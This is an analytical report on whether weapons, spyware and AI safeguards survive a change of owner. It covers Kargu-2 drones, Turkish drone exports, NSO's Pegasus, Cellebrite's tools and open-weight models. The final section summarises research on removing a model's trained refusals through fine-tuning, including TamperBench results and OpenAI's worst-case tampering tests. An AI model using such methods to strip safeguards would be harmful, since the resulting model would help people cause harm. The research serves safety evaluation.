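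The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, though many news outlets took its report to mean that robots might have killed people on their own for the first time. The "or" in the panel's wording leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints a 2021 analysis from The Verge that makes these points. In it, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same from outside whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Jack McDonald of King's College London noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to link any death to one weapon.

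Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had chosen their own targets. Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) confirmed several uses of the Kargu-2 in Libya. They said it flew autonomously only to reach the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, likewise said an operator had to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Türkiye's defence procurement chief, accepted that autonomous attack was technically possible, but said the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

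Demir's answer depends on one army's procedure. It would be reassuring if Turkish soldiers had operated every Kargu-2 in Libya, but it is little evidence of what Libyan crews did, and the public evidence does not establish who operated the drones. STM's descriptions of the product don't settle the question either. The product text in *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (sUAS News, 2020) referred to both autonomous and manual modes, while STM's undated brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* states that the operator fully performs the strike. It therefore remains unproven that a Kargu-2 picked a target in Libya without human approval, or that anyone died as a result.

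In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu thinks the search for a first robot killing distracts from whether the weapon could distinguish lawful targets from protected people where its users sent it. Software that recognises uniforms may work against a regular army, but fighters in civil wars often wear civilian clothes. The software may also fail to detect that a retreating soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu argues that commanders could avoid nearly all of the difficulty in telling fighters from civilians by using the drone only where they expect no civilians. That restriction would be an operating condition that a new owner fighting in towns could not meet.

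STM now sells the Kargu in Europe. STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced a contract in January 2026 with an unnamed member of both NATO and the European Union. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reported that the company had confirmed the plan to Janes, a defence publication. STM will fit the drones to armoured vehicles and align them with the customer's "doctrines", and it says that operators control both target detection and the attack. The sale therefore confirms the export of a weapon with autonomous functions, but not of an autonomous attack mode.

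STM's other publicity makes that distinction less clear. STM (2025) released footage in which six Kargus detected a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, divided the targets among themselves and dived at them. The company said each drone could make its own decisions without a central command unit. It has also called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but its brochure for the drone, *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System*, describes a human in the loop when that version attacks. A buyer would need to know whether the software enforces the human's role or lets a new owner remove it.

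### Did the change of owner cause the deaths?

In the African strikes, armies used imported drones in ways that killed many civilians, but the strikes alone don't show that different rules were the cause. Poor training, bad intelligence or a deliberate decision to kill civilians could also explain a strike on a market.

Lack of flying skill explains little of what happened in Burkina Faso, where the crews appear to have hit what they aimed at. Turkish companies may send staff to a buyer's country for a year or more to train its personnel, according to people interviewed by Crisis Group. It is unclear how much of this training covers telling a market from a gathering of fighters, which is a different skill from operating a drone.

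Faulty intelligence is a better explanation for the Nigerian strike. The military bombed worshippers at Tudun Biri after a tip that people had gathered there to prepare a terrorist attack, and the government called the strike a mistake. No sensor can correct a false tip if the crew accepts it. Doctrine matters here too, because an army that requires a second source or longer observation has more chances to discover the error.

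In Burkina Faso, the evidence suggests a willingness to kill civilians that extends beyond drone strikes. Human Rights Watch documented 57 incidents between January 2023 and August 2025 in which government forces, allied militias and JNIM killed at least 1,840 civilians. In February 2024, soldiers executed 223 people in the villages of Nondin and Soro after accusing them of helping JNIM. Four months after the drone strike on Bouro's market, soldiers and militiamen attacked the village on the ground and killed 19 relatives of one man. Human Rights Watch concluded that attacks on the Fulani, an ethnic group that government forces accuse of supporting JNIM, may be government policy.

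Its earlier research recorded many abuses by all sides between 2017 and May 2022, so the pattern was largely in place before the TB2s could have influenced it. The drone, or a gap in the training that came with it, is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the deaths. More plausibly, the purchase gave the army another way to act on attitudes it already had, including in areas its soldiers could not easily reach.

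A safety assurance for an armed drone normally assumes operators who are trying to avoid mistakes, as the original operators were in the desert-drone example. A new owner who regards everyone in an area as an enemy creates a different problem, because a confirmation step can then work as designed without protecting anyone.

It is harder to separate the effect of doctrine from that of deliberate targeting. The strike on the market near Boulkessi could fit either explanation, since a commander might accept many civilian deaths to kill a few fighters, or might see no difference between civilians and fighters. Burkina Faso's rules of engagement for these strikes are not public. Outsiders can only infer the rules from the strikes, so using them to explain the strikes would be circular.

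A stronger test would compare the same type of drone under different owners in similar wars. Ukraine's record is a poor comparison because its crews used TB2s against Russian tanks and military installations, not insurgents living among civilians. More experienced users might not do better in such a comparison. Amnesty has documented American air strikes in Somalia that killed and injured civilians, in many cases apparently in violation of the laws of war. The evidence therefore at best suggests that a change of rules was to blame. It more firmly supports the narrower point that having an accurate weapon does not make an army select its targets carefully.

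### Might less precise weapons have killed more?

The United States, Britain and Israel, the main users of large armed drones until about 2015, claimed that precise strikes minimised civilian casualties, as Inkstick's *Deep Dive* recounts. A defender of drone exports to Africa could similarly argue that without TB2s, Burkina Faso might have relied more on artillery, unguided bombs or raids by soldiers. The soldiers at Nondin and Soro killed more people than any single drone strike on Drone Wars UK's list.

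This is a serious reply, but it holds only if drone strikes replace other attacks. Drones may also lead to more attacks because they are cheap and do not put a pilot at risk. In ADF's *African Militaries' Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025), the analyst Zecharias Zelalem argues that these advantages can make governments more confident of victory and less willing to negotiate. Crisis Group also warns that lower costs and fewer military casualties may tempt governments into operations they would otherwise avoid.

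The two effects can be combined in a simple identity:

civilian deaths = number of attacks × average civilian deaths per attack

If guided weapons halve the average number of civilian deaths per attack but cheap drones triple the number of attacks, civilian deaths rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If the number of attacks stays the same, deaths fall by half. These figures are invented, and the data needed to replace them are missing. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to count all attacks, by weapon, before and after the drones arrived. They would also need to separate strikes aimed at fighters from strikes aimed at crowds, because greater precision can make strikes on crowds deadlier.

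### The exporters' position

By early 2025, 48 states operated armed drones of roughly the TB2's class or larger, according to Drone Wars UK, and 23 of them had first acquired such drones from Türkiye. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that in 2025 states were producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. No binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

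Türkiye rejects the charge that it sells armed drones indiscriminately. Its officials told Crisis Group that the defence ministry reviews each sale with the foreign ministry and the defence procurement agency. They said that Türkiye bans exports to countries it expects to violate humanitarian or human rights law, and that its contracts forbid buyers to target civilians. Some Western defence experts described the policy to Crisis Group as "no-questions-asked". The sales to Burkina Faso and Mali count against the official account, or at least suggest that the reviews are lenient, because Western governments had generally been reluctant to arm those countries.

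Some Turkish officials also argue that drones let weaker states deter stronger opponents. That may be true of a country facing invasion, but it is less relevant where a government uses drones against insurgents in its own villages. Turkish officials and industry representatives could point out that, if Türkiye stopped selling drones, buyers would turn to China or Iran, whose drones are cheaper and, according to analysts, less precise.

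In December 2023, Crisis Group recommended that Türkiye ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but not ratified, and enforce it strictly. The treaty requires its members to control exports of conventional weapons. Crisis Group also recommended that Türkiye pay closer attention to oversight and end-use requirements, and work with other NATO members on practices that protect civilians and reduce the risk of escalation.

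Sellers have some influence after delivery. Buyers depend on Turkish companies for maintenance, software upgrades and certain munitions. Türkiye itself relied on foreign parts, and in 2020 Canada barred the use of its targeting sensors on TB2s. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Türkiye briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism. But a suspension does not remove drones that a buyer already has, and Crisis Group notes that commercial and political interests often discourage sellers from cancelling future sales.

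Drone Wars UK asks exporters to investigate civilian harm from the drones they sell and to publish the results. This would help enforce the Turkish contracts' ban on targeting civilians, which is difficult to do if the seller relies on the buyer's account of who died. Burkina Faso's state media, for example, described the dead in all three strikes as fighters.

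## Do surveillance vendors' conditions bind their customers?

Turkish officials say their drone contracts forbid buyers from targeting civilians. Such a ban works only if the seller can detect a breach and act on it. The surveillance trade offers better evidence on both points than the arms trade, because one vendor has published its contract terms and a lawsuit has exposed its internal documents.

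NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that secretly takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone and camera. Cellebrite, also Israeli, sells tools that extract data from phones the police have already seized. Neither product is mainly an AI system, but both vendors rely on the same kinds of promise that a seller of face-matching or target-recognition software would.

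### From vetting to termination

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) describes the company's conditions in unusual detail. NSO then had 60 customers in 40 countries, all intelligence, police or military agencies.

Before a sale, NSO staff scored the country using published indices of corruption, political stability and civil freedoms. They also graded the proposed sale from A to D, based on the product, the agency, the number of phones it could target at once and the length of the contract. The score and grade together gave a risk level. NSO ruled out grade D sales and sent high-risk ones to a committee with a veto. It also refused to sell to a list of more than 55 countries. In the year to April 2021, it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales over human rights concerns.

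At this stage NSO could check a country's laws and public record, but it had to trust much of what the agency said about its plans. All five committee members also had ties to NSO or Novalpina, the investment firm behind it. They were NSO's chief executive, executive chairman and general counsel, and a founding partner and a senior adviser of Novalpina. NSO described the adviser as independent.

In the contract, customers also promised to use Pegasus only against serious crime and terrorism, to obtain any warrant the law required, and to have an independent authority approve surveillance in writing. They promised not to target people for their political opinions or for defending human rights. The contract's definition of terrorism prevailed over any different definition in domestic law, so a government could not widen its permitted uses by redefining the term. But NSO said it could not see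 whom its customers targeted, so it had to trust them to respect the limits on purpose and obtain the warrants.

Customers also had to tell NSO immediately if they learned of misuse. An agency that has deliberately spied on a journalist has little reason to report itself to a supplier that may then cut it off. Of the 12 reports of misuse NSO examined in 2020, 11 came from outside whistleblowers, the media or non-governmental organisations.

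NSO could audit a customer only when investigating suspected misuse. The customer then had to hand over system logs, which NSO called tamper-proof, and explain why it had targeted the person in question. If it refused, NSO would suspend its access immediately. The logs showed investigators far more than NSO could see at other times, but they still had to judge whether the customer had good reason to suspect the target. The bigger weakness was that someone first had to report the suspected misuse, and Pegasus is designed to go unnoticed by its targets. Between investigations, NSO monitored customers mainly by talking to them and reading public reports.

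The last step was suspension or termination. Of the 12 reports in 2020, seven went no further, either because NSO lacked information or because the complaint clearly didn't involve its system. Of the other five, one ended in termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published its figures. By its own count, NSO had disconnected five customers since 2016 after misuse investigations and dropped another five over human rights concerns, losing more than $100 million in revenue. If those figures are right, NSO did carry out its threat to terminate customers.

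### What NSO could see

NSO wrote in 2021 that it did not operate Pegasus and had no visibility into its use. Internal documents analysed in Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) show that customers kept the dashboard and the stolen data on their own premises, but that NSO ran the servers that delivered the attacks and carried the data back. NSO's support centre also monitored alerts from every customer's system around the clock. A 2018 product description told customers that support staff could see security alerts but no data about targets. Amnesty International infers that NSO must have received some information about failed or exposed attacks. This is plausible, but it does not show that NSO's staff knew who the targets were.

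The system itself enforced some of the limits. Each licence capped the number of targets and listed the countries where the customer could use Pegasus. Before an infection could proceed, the system checked the phone's country code and current location against that list. NSO's lawyer also told a court that customers could use Pegasus only in the territories for which they had licences, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct.

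These checks were technical locks, and they worked because software can easily read a country code, whereas whether a phone belongs to a terrorism suspect or a reporter is hard for it to detect. NSO said in 2021 that it had not yet determined whether any technology could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. It appears to have had a system called "Abuse Prevention", but according to Amnesty, this protected NSO and the customer from exposure by managing restrictions such as how often the customer could attack the same person.

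NSO's training material also conflicts with its account of who the targets were. The company wrote that Pegasus collected data only from suspected criminals and terrorists whom the customer had identified in advance. Yet an NSO presentation suggested infecting the phones of people around a target ("close-circle infection") when the target had no smartphone or was too careful. A suspect's brother or colleague is not a suspect, even if some countries might allow a warrant for that person. A customer who followed the training could therefore break the purpose limit NSO described publicly.

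### What the WhatsApp ruling decided

In May 2019, WhatsApp discovered that NSO's Pegasus spyware was reaching phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling software. The attack affected about 1,400 devices, including those of journalists, activists and dissidents. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that a court exhibit gave locations for 1,223 of the targets, including 456 in Mexico, 100 in India, 82 in Bahrain and one in the United States, where NSO's licences barred most customers from using Pegasus. The US case doesn't prove that the location check failed, since Amnesty thinks NSO probably exempted its own demonstration systems.

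WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in October 2019. On 20 December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated US and Californian anti-hacking laws and had broken WhatsApp's terms of service. *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* (Lubin, 2025) explains that the hacking ruling had a narrow basis. NSO could lawfully send messages through WhatsApp's servers, as any user can, but it exceeded that permission when it obtained information from the servers about the targets' devices. Hamilton also concluded that NSO had accepted WhatsApp's terms, because it had withheld evidence about whether it had done so.

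A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported that in October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO has appealed the liability findings, the damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

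The case settled very little about NSO's customers. They were not defendants, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) excludes foreign governments from the injunction. Hamilton had kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, and she considered the injunction as if nothing were known about the targets. She also declined to weigh evidence about how foreign governments used Pegasus abroad. The case therefore did not decide whether any government had a good reason to target any of the 1,400, whether it broke its contract with NSO by doing so, or whether a vendor is responsible for a customer's choice of target.

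NSO and WhatsApp disagreed about who had carried out the attacks. NSO maintained that only its customers collected users' information. According to The Record, WhatsApp argued that the customers' role was "minimal" because they only had to enter a phone number and press Install. Hamilton's summary of the evidence is closer to WhatsApp's version. It says that NSO built a modified WhatsApp app and used it to install spyware through WhatsApp's servers.

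An appeal court had already ruled in 2021 that NSO could not claim the legal immunity of its state customers. Together with Hamilton's ruling, this suggests that a vendor that helps run its product may be liable for its own part, even if a government chooses the targets. Lubin considers the precedent limited because several findings were penalties for NSO's refusal to produce evidence and did not resolve the legal questions. A defendant that produced evidence might do better. Other suits against spyware companies, including one against NSO by the widow of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, failed because the courts decided they lacked jurisdiction or were the wrong place to hear the case.

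The injunction has since been hard to enforce. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence was a statement from a Meta investigator who had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain how the investigator had found them, because spyware makers could use that information to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused the request in October for lack of clear and convincing evidence. Even with a court order and substantial resources, WhatsApp couldn't prove a breach without making later ones harder to detect. A vendor with only a contract is unlikely to find a breach easier to prove.

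### Cellebrite's tools in Jordan

Police who use Cellebrite's tools usually have the phone in their hands and often have a legal power to search it. It is harder to tell whether that power is compatible with human rights. *From Protest to Peril*, published in January 2026 by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, presents seven cases in which Jordanian authorities used the tools on the phones of activists, a student organiser, a human rights defender and a citizen journalist. The cases took place between late 2023 and mid-2025, during protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza.

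Citizen Lab examined four of the phones itself. It found, for example, that two iPhones had been paired with a device whose identifier also appeared in software files digitally signed by Cellebrite. The other three cases came from court records in which the police named the product. These records are better evidence of attempts than of successes, because in two of them the police reported that they could not unlock the phone or proceed with the extraction.

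A student refused to give officers a passcode, so the officers unlocked the phone by holding it up to the student's face. When the student later collected the phone, the passcode was on tape stuck to the back. In another case, the police needed only to establish whether a youth activist had used a particular social media account on the phone, but they copied all the data they could get, including passwords. They found no trace of the account. A court fined a human rights defender 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) over posts on X that criticised Arab governments' policies towards Israel.

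Authorities invoked Jordan's 2023 Cybercrime Law in five of the seven cases. The law criminalizes spreading "fake news" about national security and publishing material that incites "sedition". A vendor that asked only whether the police had a legal basis would probably have approved most of these searches. Citizen Lab argues that this is the wrong test, because Jordan has ratified a treaty that protects peaceful dissent. Cellebrite's stated standard is also stricter than domestic law. The company says it pursues only customers it believes will act lawfully and respect privacy and human rights, an assurance Citizen Lab (2026) quoted in a letter to Cellebrite's public relations firm.

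Jordan had used the tools since at least 2020, so Cellebrite could not have considered the 2023 law when it first vetted the country. The rules for using the tools changed while Jordan still had them, much as rules can change when a drone passes to another army. Cellebrite would have had to vet Jordan again to notice the change.

In its first reply, Cellebrite did not dispute any of the findings. It said that lawful and ethical use was "paramount", that it had an ethics committee that included outside specialists, and that it did not comment on specifics. Citizen Lab then asked what vetting Cellebrite had done in Jordan, whether the committee would review the cases, and whether its contracts prohibited using its tools alongside physical coercion. It also asked Cellebrite to make its tools leave a marker unique to each customer in a phone's logs, so that investigators could tell which agency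 had extracted the data. According to Citizen Lab, Cellebrite again declined to discuss specifics.

In *What spy firm Cellebrite can't hide from investors* (2021), the digital rights group Access Now said that Cellebrite's standard sales contract did not require customers to respect human rights, report misuse or submit to audits. The contract did let Cellebrite disable its devices after misuse, but Access Now could not tell whether the company had ever done so. Unless the contract has since changed, Cellebrite has no contractual means of finding out when to use this power, whereas NSO at least reserved the right to inspect logs.

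### What happens when a vendor cuts a customer off

Cellebrite has stopped doing business with several customers, including Russia, Belarus, China and the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi security unit. Access Now welcomed the earlier withdrawals but noted that they followed years of reported abuses, public pressure and court petitions by activists. This suggests that the company's own checks did not prompt them.

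Cellebrite's withdrawal from Russia didn't stop the use of tools already in the country. Their core features work without an internet connection, and a year after Cellebrite halted sales, Russian authorities boasted that they were still using them on detainees' phones, according to Citizen Lab. Chinese police have reportedly kept acquiring Cellebrite products, so ending direct sales may not stop new supplies either.

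NSO is in a stronger position than Cellebrite to stop misuse because Pegasus depends on servers that NSO runs and needs new ways into phones as manufacturers close the old ones. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NSO employee testified that the company had disconnected the service in 10 cases of severe abuse. One of the targets in those cases was Princess Haya. A senior British judge found that her former husband, the ruler of Dubai, had used Pegasus to hack her phone. The contrast with Cellebrite suggests that a vendor's power to stop misuse depends more on how the product works than on what the contract says.

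Even completely disconnecting a customer does little for people whose data it already has. Pegasus customers store what they collect on their own servers. The spyware can also collect passwords and other login details, which may let an agency keep reading a person's online accounts after the infection ends. NSO's contract lists deleting the data as one possible remedy, but NSO would have to trust the customer to delete every copy. NSO says that confidentiality prevents it from telling victims about any remedy, or even acknowledging that a particular government is its customer. Victims who don't know about the surveillance can't change their passwords, warn their contacts or sue.

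Cutting off Jordan now could protect the next person the police arrest, but it would not undo a conviction or return the fine. If the tools work offline, the police could keep using them until Cellebrite disabled them or phone makers' updates made them obsolete.

### Who finds the misuse?

On the public evidence, outsiders have found much more misuse than the vendors' own checks. Of NSO's 12 misuse reports in 2020, 11 came from outside the company. WhatsApp discovered the 2019 attack, and Citizen Lab and its partners identified 39 cases of Pegasus targeting in Jordan alone between 2019 and 2023. Amnesty found in 2024 that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools to unlock activists' phones and then installed spyware on them. Citizen Lab concluded that someone had used Cellebrite's technology on the Kenyan activist Boniface Mwangi's phone in July 2025, while he did not have it, according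 to The Hacker News (2026).

This comparison favours the outsiders because they publish their findings and vendors mostly don't. NSO or Cellebrite may have discovered and stopped misuse without telling anyone, but neither has published enough to support that possibility. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that in January 2026 NSO answered none of the due diligence questions in an investor guide to high-risk technologies.

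NSO said in 2021 that allegations of misuse over the previous three years had amounted to less than 0.5% of the occasions on which customers used Pegasus. This figure counts only misuse that someone noticed and reported, so it is weak evidence about a product designed to go unnoticed by its targets. As a hypothetical example, if customers had used Pegasus 10,000 times and misused it 1,000 times, but only 40 cases had come to light, the allegation rate would be 0.4% and the true rate of misuse would be 10%.

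Outside researchers miss cases too. They mostly examine phones whose owners suspect something and know whom to ask, so their counts probably leave out people without such contacts. Their method also depends on traces that the vendor could remove. NSO built separate servers and accounts for each customer to keep its operations secret, which inadvertently let Amnesty work out which attacks came from the same customer. Cellebrite's tools leave no equivalent trace of which customer used them, so Citizen Lab asked for one.

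### A setting that the vendor only recommends

AI products add a further difficulty, because their safety can depend on a setting that the customer is free to change. Face-matching software compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces, scores the similarity of each pair and reports the pairs that pass its confidence threshold. In an invented example, a police force searches a gallery of 200,000 faces for a person who isn't in it. At the vendor's recommended threshold, the software wrongly matches one pair in a million:

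expected false matches per search = 200,000 × 0.000001 = 0.2

That is about one false match in every five searches. If the force then lowers the threshold and the error rate rises to one pair in 10,000, the same search returns 20 false matches on average. If the force ignores the threshold and asks for the five closest faces, it gets five innocent people every time.

The force may have a good reason to lower the threshold, since a high one also misses genuine matches. But the vendor's accuracy figure then no longer applies to the officers' results. If the software runs on the force's own computers, the vendor may never learn of the change. If the vendor hosts the software, it could log the threshold in every request and reject any that was too low, much as NSO's system checked a phone's country before infecting it.

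Even a vendor that hosts the system couldn't tell from the request whether the photograph showed a robbery suspect or a peaceful protester. It also couldn't tell whether a detective treated the match as a lead or as sufficient grounds for an arrest. The contract could forbid searches for peaceful protesters and arrests based on a match alone, but the vendor would probably hear of a breach only if a defence lawyer, a journalist or someone inside the force revealed it.

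## What happens to an open-weight model's safeguards when others modify it?

A new owner of an open-weight model can change its trained refusals, because they are stored in the weights, which the owner can download and retrain. This allows far more change than lowering a confidence threshold, which a police force can raise again later and which leaves the underlying software the same.

### Why a refusal can be undone

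A language model's developer first trains it to predict text from a huge collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. The developer then trains it on examples of good behaviour, such as declining to help someone build a weapon. This later training makes a refusal the most likely reply to such a request, but it generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Both stages adjust the same weights, and neither adds a separate safety component, so further training can make a refusal unlikely again.

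A developer that hosts its model can back up the model's refusals by monitoring use, limiting requests and closing accounts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy. It can publish a filter with the weights to screen requests and answers for harmful content, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They still recommend supplying a filter, because it helps careful users prevent accidents.

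Flaws are also harder to repair in an open-weight model. A host can correct a flaw for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. Only one skilled team needs to remove the safeguards, because it can then upload its altered copy for people with no expertise to download and run. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

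### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

A new owner can accidentally lose a model's safeguards. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on its old contracts so that it drafts in the house style. The training rewards only good drafting, so the model's refusal of dangerous requests may weaken as a side effect. The firm would probably not notice, since its staff have no reason to make such requests.

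In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that training a model on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could compromise its safeguards, as Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. They also showed that training on harmless data could weaken the safeguards.

Clear documentation of the risk could help the law firm, which would presumably retest and repair its model if it knew about the problem. Documentation would not stop a person who wants to remove the refusals.

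### What TamperBench measured

Earlier studies of tampering used different models, methods and scores, so their results were hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Two of the nine kinds of modification involved training the model on ordinary book text, to imitate a developer with innocent aims. Six involved training it on harmful material in various forms. The last altered the model's internal states while it ran, without changing its weights.

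Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings for each model and each kind of fine-tuning, for a total of 6,720 training runs (40 × 8 × 21). They tried only one combination for the method that alters internal states, because each run took seven to eight times as much computing resources as fine-tuning.

From each set of 40, they kept the version with the highest harmfulness score, provided that it had lost no more than 10% of its general ability. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that originally got 45% right could fall no lower than 40.5%. This limit excludes versions whose general ability was badly damaged by tampering. Without it, the version of one Qwen model with the highest harmfulness score got 18% of the questions right, down from 59% before tampering.

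The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. Another AI model grades each answer to a set of harmful requests on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The score combines these grades, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the tested model complied with 80% of the requests.

In all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. Among models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights and no added defences, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective kind, a form of fine-tuning on harmful examples, averaged 0.84 across the models, and the other five that used harmful material averaged 0.76 to 0.82. A defence against only one of these would therefore leave an attacker with others that work nearly as well.

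These scores are not due to tampering alone, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before it was modified. They also depend on which model does the grading. With a second grading model, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious tampering was 0.76 instead of 0.85, though the main comparisons between models still held. The finding that every model is vulnerable is therefore more reliable than any particular score.

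Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaging 0.35 across the two harmless kinds. That figure probably overstates the damage from a typical accident, because it comes from the most harmful of the 40 settings. Using the most harmful setting is a fair way to test for attacks, since an attacker could also try all 40 and choose it, but the law firm would choose whichever setting drafted the best contracts.

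More initial safety training did not reliably help. Among the Qwen models, versions with the developer's later training generally scored lower after tampering than versions without it. The Llama models showed the opposite, apparently because the later training had also made them better at following instructions. A buyer therefore can't use a model's behavior on delivery to judge how well it will resist tampering.

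### Added defences and larger models

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with added defences. Most of these defences made little difference. The CRL version held up somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against 0.35 for the undefended model. But its worst-case score was 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.88.

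TAR, another of the five, lowered the worst case by 0.12 and refused more often after malicious tampering. But before any tampering, it got only about 18% of the general questions right, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because TAR often gave its answer in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader that allowed for this raised its score to only 24%. Few buyers would want a model that had lost so much ability. Hossain and colleagues also made 21 defended models of their own by applying seven defences to each of three models, and again found none that resisted every kind of tampering while staying useful.

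They then ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 settings for each kind of tampering. The table compares the larger models' highest scores with those of smaller models from the same families.

| Model family and tampering | Score with 8 billion weights | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct training on harmful examples | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Llama 3, direct training on harmful examples | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
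| Qwen3, the most effective kind in the main test | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

Larger size did not protect the safeguards in these two models. Two models are a small sample, but OpenAI reported a similar result for its larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Further training cut that model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general ability.

### Compliance is not the same as help

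A model can comply with a harmful request and still be of no use to the person asking. TamperBench's grader checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, but detailed instructions can be both and still be wrong. After malicious tampering, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights refused about as rarely as one with 8 billion, but it scored lower for harmfulness because it was less capable and gave vaguer, less convincing answers.

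How much a model really helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker could have done without it. If a search engine or an older model gives the same answer, the new model adds little. The 10% cap on lost ability rules out the most damaged models, but it doesn't show how much the others would help, because a general knowledge test doesn't measure skill at making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Hossain and colleagues therefore show that refusals can be removed from all these models, but not how much danger this creates.

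### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can look for that danger by tampering with a model themselves before they release it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train a finished model further but could not build one of this quality from scratch.

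The OpenAI team first removed the refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The team compared both versions with o3, a model that OpenAI hosted and had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The test exposed abilities that an ordinary safety evaluation would have missed. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the normal gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

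The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access. The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

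Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their comparison with other open models may have overstated the increase, because they did not give those models the same extra training.

The resulting assurance applies only to an attacker with the assumed budget, data and tools, who probably could not have made gpt-oss much more capable than o3 in these two fields in 2025. This is more useful than evidence that the released version refuses harmful requests, because it accounts for how a new owner could modify the model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data or more elaborate tools might have produced a more capable model. They also used mostly harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and did not test other fields in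 which a modified model might cause harm.

The claim also becomes less reliable over time, because an attacker in 2027 can use the same download with better tools, and OpenAI can't recall it. The hacking results can't be used to judge newer open-weight models. As Wallace and colleagues recognise, comparing each release with the models already available has a further weakness, since a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. A developer therefore also needs a limit on risk that stays fixed from one release to the next.

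Tse and colleagues propose making worst-case tests a standard step before any release of a leading open-weight model. They would also set a lower limit on dangerous ability than for a hosted model, since the developer can't add controls after release. As of early 2026, however, the industry had no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

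### Licences and documentation that disappear

Developers usually describe a model's limits in a model card, a document published with the weights, and may add a use policy that forbids certain purposes. A fine-tuned version keeps the original model's abilities, but it comes with these documents only if someone copies them.

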